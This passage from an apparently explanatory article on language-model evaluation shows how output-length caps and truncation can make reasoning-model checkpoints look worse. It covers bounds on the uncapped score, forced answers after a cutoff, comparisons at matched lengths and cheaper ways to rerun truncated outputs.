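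Next, the evaluator plots the truncation rate beside the score for every checkpoint. If the score falls before truncation rises, something other than the cap caused at least the early part of the fall.

*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) quickly screens for results that need a closer look. It multiplies the truncation rate by the pass rate of truncated outputs minus that of finished outputs, and flags any result where the product is at least 0.04 in absolute value. This product equals the overall pass rate minus the pass rate among finished outputs.

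For Phi-4-reasoning-plus on one task, 95.7% of outputs were truncated, and their pass rate was 31 points lower than that of finished outputs. Multiplying the two gives about −0.30. After the researchers raised the cap to 24,287 tokens, truncation fell to 8.1% and the product to about −0.02. The product is useful for detecting a truncation problem but unreliable for correcting scores, because finished outputs tend to come from easier questions.

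The evaluator then reruns the checkpoints on both sides of the drop with two and four times the original cap. In the constructed example, doubling the cap raises the score at step 3,000 from 0.42 to 0.77. At step 4,000, the score rises from 0.04 to 0.42 with a doubled cap and to 0.77 with a fourfold cap, so the drop could look like a real decline if the evaluator tested only the doubled cap. At step 5,000, a fourfold cap gives only 0.42. If truncation is still high and the score is still rising, the evaluator needs a larger cap before drawing a conclusion.

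Everything else has to stay fixed. Verma cites a survey by Pape and colleagues (2026) in which one distilled reasoning model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five engines. The same survey found that only about 36% of papers that ran models locally and released no code named the engine. *A Sober Look* found differences of up to 8% between computer clusters, and standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between runs that differed only in their random seed. It recommends at least ten seeds for a benchmark as small as AIME, where one question is worth 3.3 points. A drop in a single run of 30 questions may just be random variation.

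Reading the ends of a random sample of truncated outputs helps to show whether they were looping or still making progress.

Finally, the evaluator compares the checkpoints at a cap where both scores have levelled off. McFadyen and colleagues measure levelling off by the slope at the largest budget:

slope = (score at the cap − score at half the cap) ÷ log₁₀ 2.

They treat a score gain of less than one point per tenfold increase in tokens as a plateau, a strict standard equal to about 0.3 points per doubling. It works for their curves because they calculate both scores from the same runs. Between separate runs, chance would usually produce a larger difference, so an evaluator who reruns the model needs a looser standard, chosen in advance.

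### Bounds on the uncapped score

Even without a rerun, the score and the truncation rate limit what the uncapped score could be. Let S be the measured score, T the truncation rate, and u the unknown share of truncated outputs that would have ended with a right answer. If truncated outputs score zero and finished outputs would stay the same, then

uncapped score = S + uT.

Since u lies between 0 and 1, the uncapped score lies between S and S + T. The constructed example gives these ranges:

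| Training step | Score | Truncation rate | Possible uncapped score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.77 | 4% | 0.77 to 0.81 |
| 3,000 | 0.42 | 48% | 0.42 to 0.90 |
| 4,000 | 0.04 | 95% | 0.04 to 0.99 |

The model's real accuracy is 0.80 at every step, which is inside all three ranges. At step 3,000, the evaluator can't tell whether ability has almost halved since step 2,000 or has improved. At step 4,000, the score gives almost no information about ability.

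The bounds are more helpful when truncation is low. Suppose a score falls from 0.80 to 0.55 while 10% of the later checkpoint's outputs are truncated. Even if all of those outputs would have been correct, the later score would rise only to 0.65, so truncation can't explain at least 15 points of the fall, though sampling error might explain some of them. The fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B described earlier is a real example of low truncation, because the cap interrupted the reasoning in almost none of its GSM8K outputs.

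The ranges are not valid if truncated outputs can earn credit. A score and truncation rate that add up to more than 100% are a warning sign. In *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*, they add up to about 125% for the model limited to 2,048 tokens, so some truncated outputs almost certainly earned credit.

In that case the lower bound should count only the right answers among finished outputs, because a truncated output that contains the right number might have gone on to a wrong answer. When Nie and colleagues ran GSM8K with a 512-token cap, 37.0% of outputs finished with the right answer and 62.6% were truncated, so the uncapped score could be anywhere from 37.0% to 99.6%. Their score at 2,048 tokens was near the top of that range.

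The other assumption fails if the prompt includes the model's length limit, because the model might then reason differently under a larger limit. The same bounds apply to a behaviour rate if the evaluator counts every truncated output as negative.

### Asking for an answer after the cut-off

An alternative to raising the cap is to stop the reasoning at a fixed point, close the reasoning field and make the model answer. Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) did this in *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, using the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. In their main method, they compared the model's probabilities for the answer letters. As a check, they also let the model write up to 16 tokens of answer.

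On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-14B scored 60.0% when made to answer after 512 tokens of reasoning, 70.8% after 2,048, 76.6% after 8,192 and 76.8% with full reasoning. If the model had already finished before the cutoff, these figures use its own answer. Replacing the reasoning with reasoning from another question lowered accuracy by 17.8 points, so the forced answers depended on the reasoning.

A forced answer removes the automatic zero, so the score should fall much more gently as the chain of thought grows. But the score then measures the quality of the model's best guess at the cap rather than the accuracy it would reach if it finished reasoning on its own. Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% on the same questions with no reasoning, and some of that would come from guessing among the listed options. Guessing would help much less on open-ended mathematics.

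Forcing an answer can also underestimate a model's accuracy, because the model might have corrected itself later. Carlon and colleagues had Qwen3-14B continue from unfinished reasoning that had previously led it to a wrong answer. It answered correctly in 20.0% to 30.1% of cases when asked for an immediate answer, and in 26.5% to 38.2% when allowed to reason for much longer first.

A model that has lost the ability to stop can still answer well when forced to. Forcing an answer therefore helps test whether the reasoning is sound, but reporting only the forced score would hide the failure to stop.

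### Comparing runs at matched lengths

Carlon and colleagues also tested two GPT-OSS models, which have low, medium and high settings for reasoning effort. They compared the answer from a completed low- or medium-effort run with the answer forced from a high-effort run on the same question after the same number of reasoning tokens. The completed runs were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate.

At a fixed stop of 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort runs' advantage came from questions that they had finished and the high-effort runs had not. Questions on which both were still running contributed between −1.0 and +3.2 points to this advantage, with no clear difference in any single comparison. The advantage therefore doesn't show that lower-effort reasoning was better token for token, and the high-effort runs could be more accurate when allowed to finish.

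The same problem would affect comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose an early checkpoint usually finishes in 4,000 tokens and a later one in 30,000. At 4,000 tokens the later checkpoint is still near the start of its reasoning, so it will probably look worse even if it solves more problems when allowed to finish. Comparing them at the same length shows which one answers better within that limit, but it can't show which has the greater ability.

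Comparing only the questions that neither run has finished removes the advantage of finishing early, but leaves a small and unusual set. In the comparison of two prompts for Qwen3-14B on GPQA Diamond, only 25 questions qualified at 8,192 tokens and one at 16,384.

Restricting the comparison instead to questions that every model finished also shrinks the sample. At a cap of 4,096 tokens, this left Guedes de Souza and Panisson with 71 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, largely because Qwen3-32B ran out of tokens on 59.7% of the full set. They treat results from fewer than 30 questions as unreliable.

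### What the patterns suggest

| What the evaluator finds | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The score falls as truncation rises, and a larger cap restores it | The cap caused the fall |
| A larger cap restores part of the score, which then levels off with few outputs truncated | The cap caused part of the fall, and the rest has another cause |
| Larger caps change neither the score nor the truncation rate | The outputs are looping or no longer stop, or they need far more tokens than the test allowed |
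| The score falls while truncation stays near zero | Ability has declined, outputs stop early without an answer, or the extractor is failing |
| The score rises as truncation falls, but stays level under a large cap | The outputs became shorter without becoming more accurate |

### When large caps cost too much

As the cap sweeps showed, quadrupling the cap rarely quadruples the number of tokens generated. At step 4,000 of the constructed example, the average output is about 32,500 tokens long under the original cap and 68,400 under the quadrupled cap.

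One run at the largest cap can also replace the runs at smaller caps. If the prompt doesn't mention the cap, the evaluator can cut the saved outputs at 32,768 and 65,536 tokens and score them again. McFadyen and colleagues draw their curves similarly, by recording the point at which each run first reached its final score. In the example, three separate runs would use about 158,000 tokens per question, compared with 68,400 for the single long run.

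An evaluator who already has the original outputs can continue just the truncated ones, for about 36,000 more tokens per question. This requires the saved tokens themselves, because converting saved text back into tokens can split the text differently. Carlon and colleagues stored the tokens for their main comparisons and restarted the model from them. Evaluators can't continue outputs this way on services that hide the reasoning text.

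When sampling is random, replacing only the truncated attempts with new ones started from scratch would tend to raise the score too much. A new attempt may happen to be short, and short outputs are more often right.

Continuing a random sample of the truncated outputs is cheaper still. If a share u of the sample ends with a right answer, the estimate of the uncapped score is S + uT, and its standard error from sampling n outputs is roughly

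T × √(u(1 − u) ÷ n).

At step 3,000, with T at 0.48 and u at 0.8, a sample of 100 gives an estimate of about 0.80 with a margin of about 4 points either way. Testing 100 outputs chosen from the whole benchmark would give a margin of about 8 points, because about half of those outputs would already have finished. If some continued outputs also reach the new cap, the evaluator can count them first as wrong and then as right to get a range.

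If the saved outputs can't be continued, rerunning a random subset of questions with a higher cap is a simpler option. In Verma's comparison, raising the cap from 256 to 1,024 tokens increased the score by 38.5 points on 512 GSM8K questions, close to the 41.7-point gain on all 1,319.

Looping outputs can use much of the remaining compute, since each one runs to the cap. The evaluator can stop an output once a detector finds sustained repetition, but should report how many outputs were stopped this way, because the detector may also stop slow reasoning that would have reached an answer.
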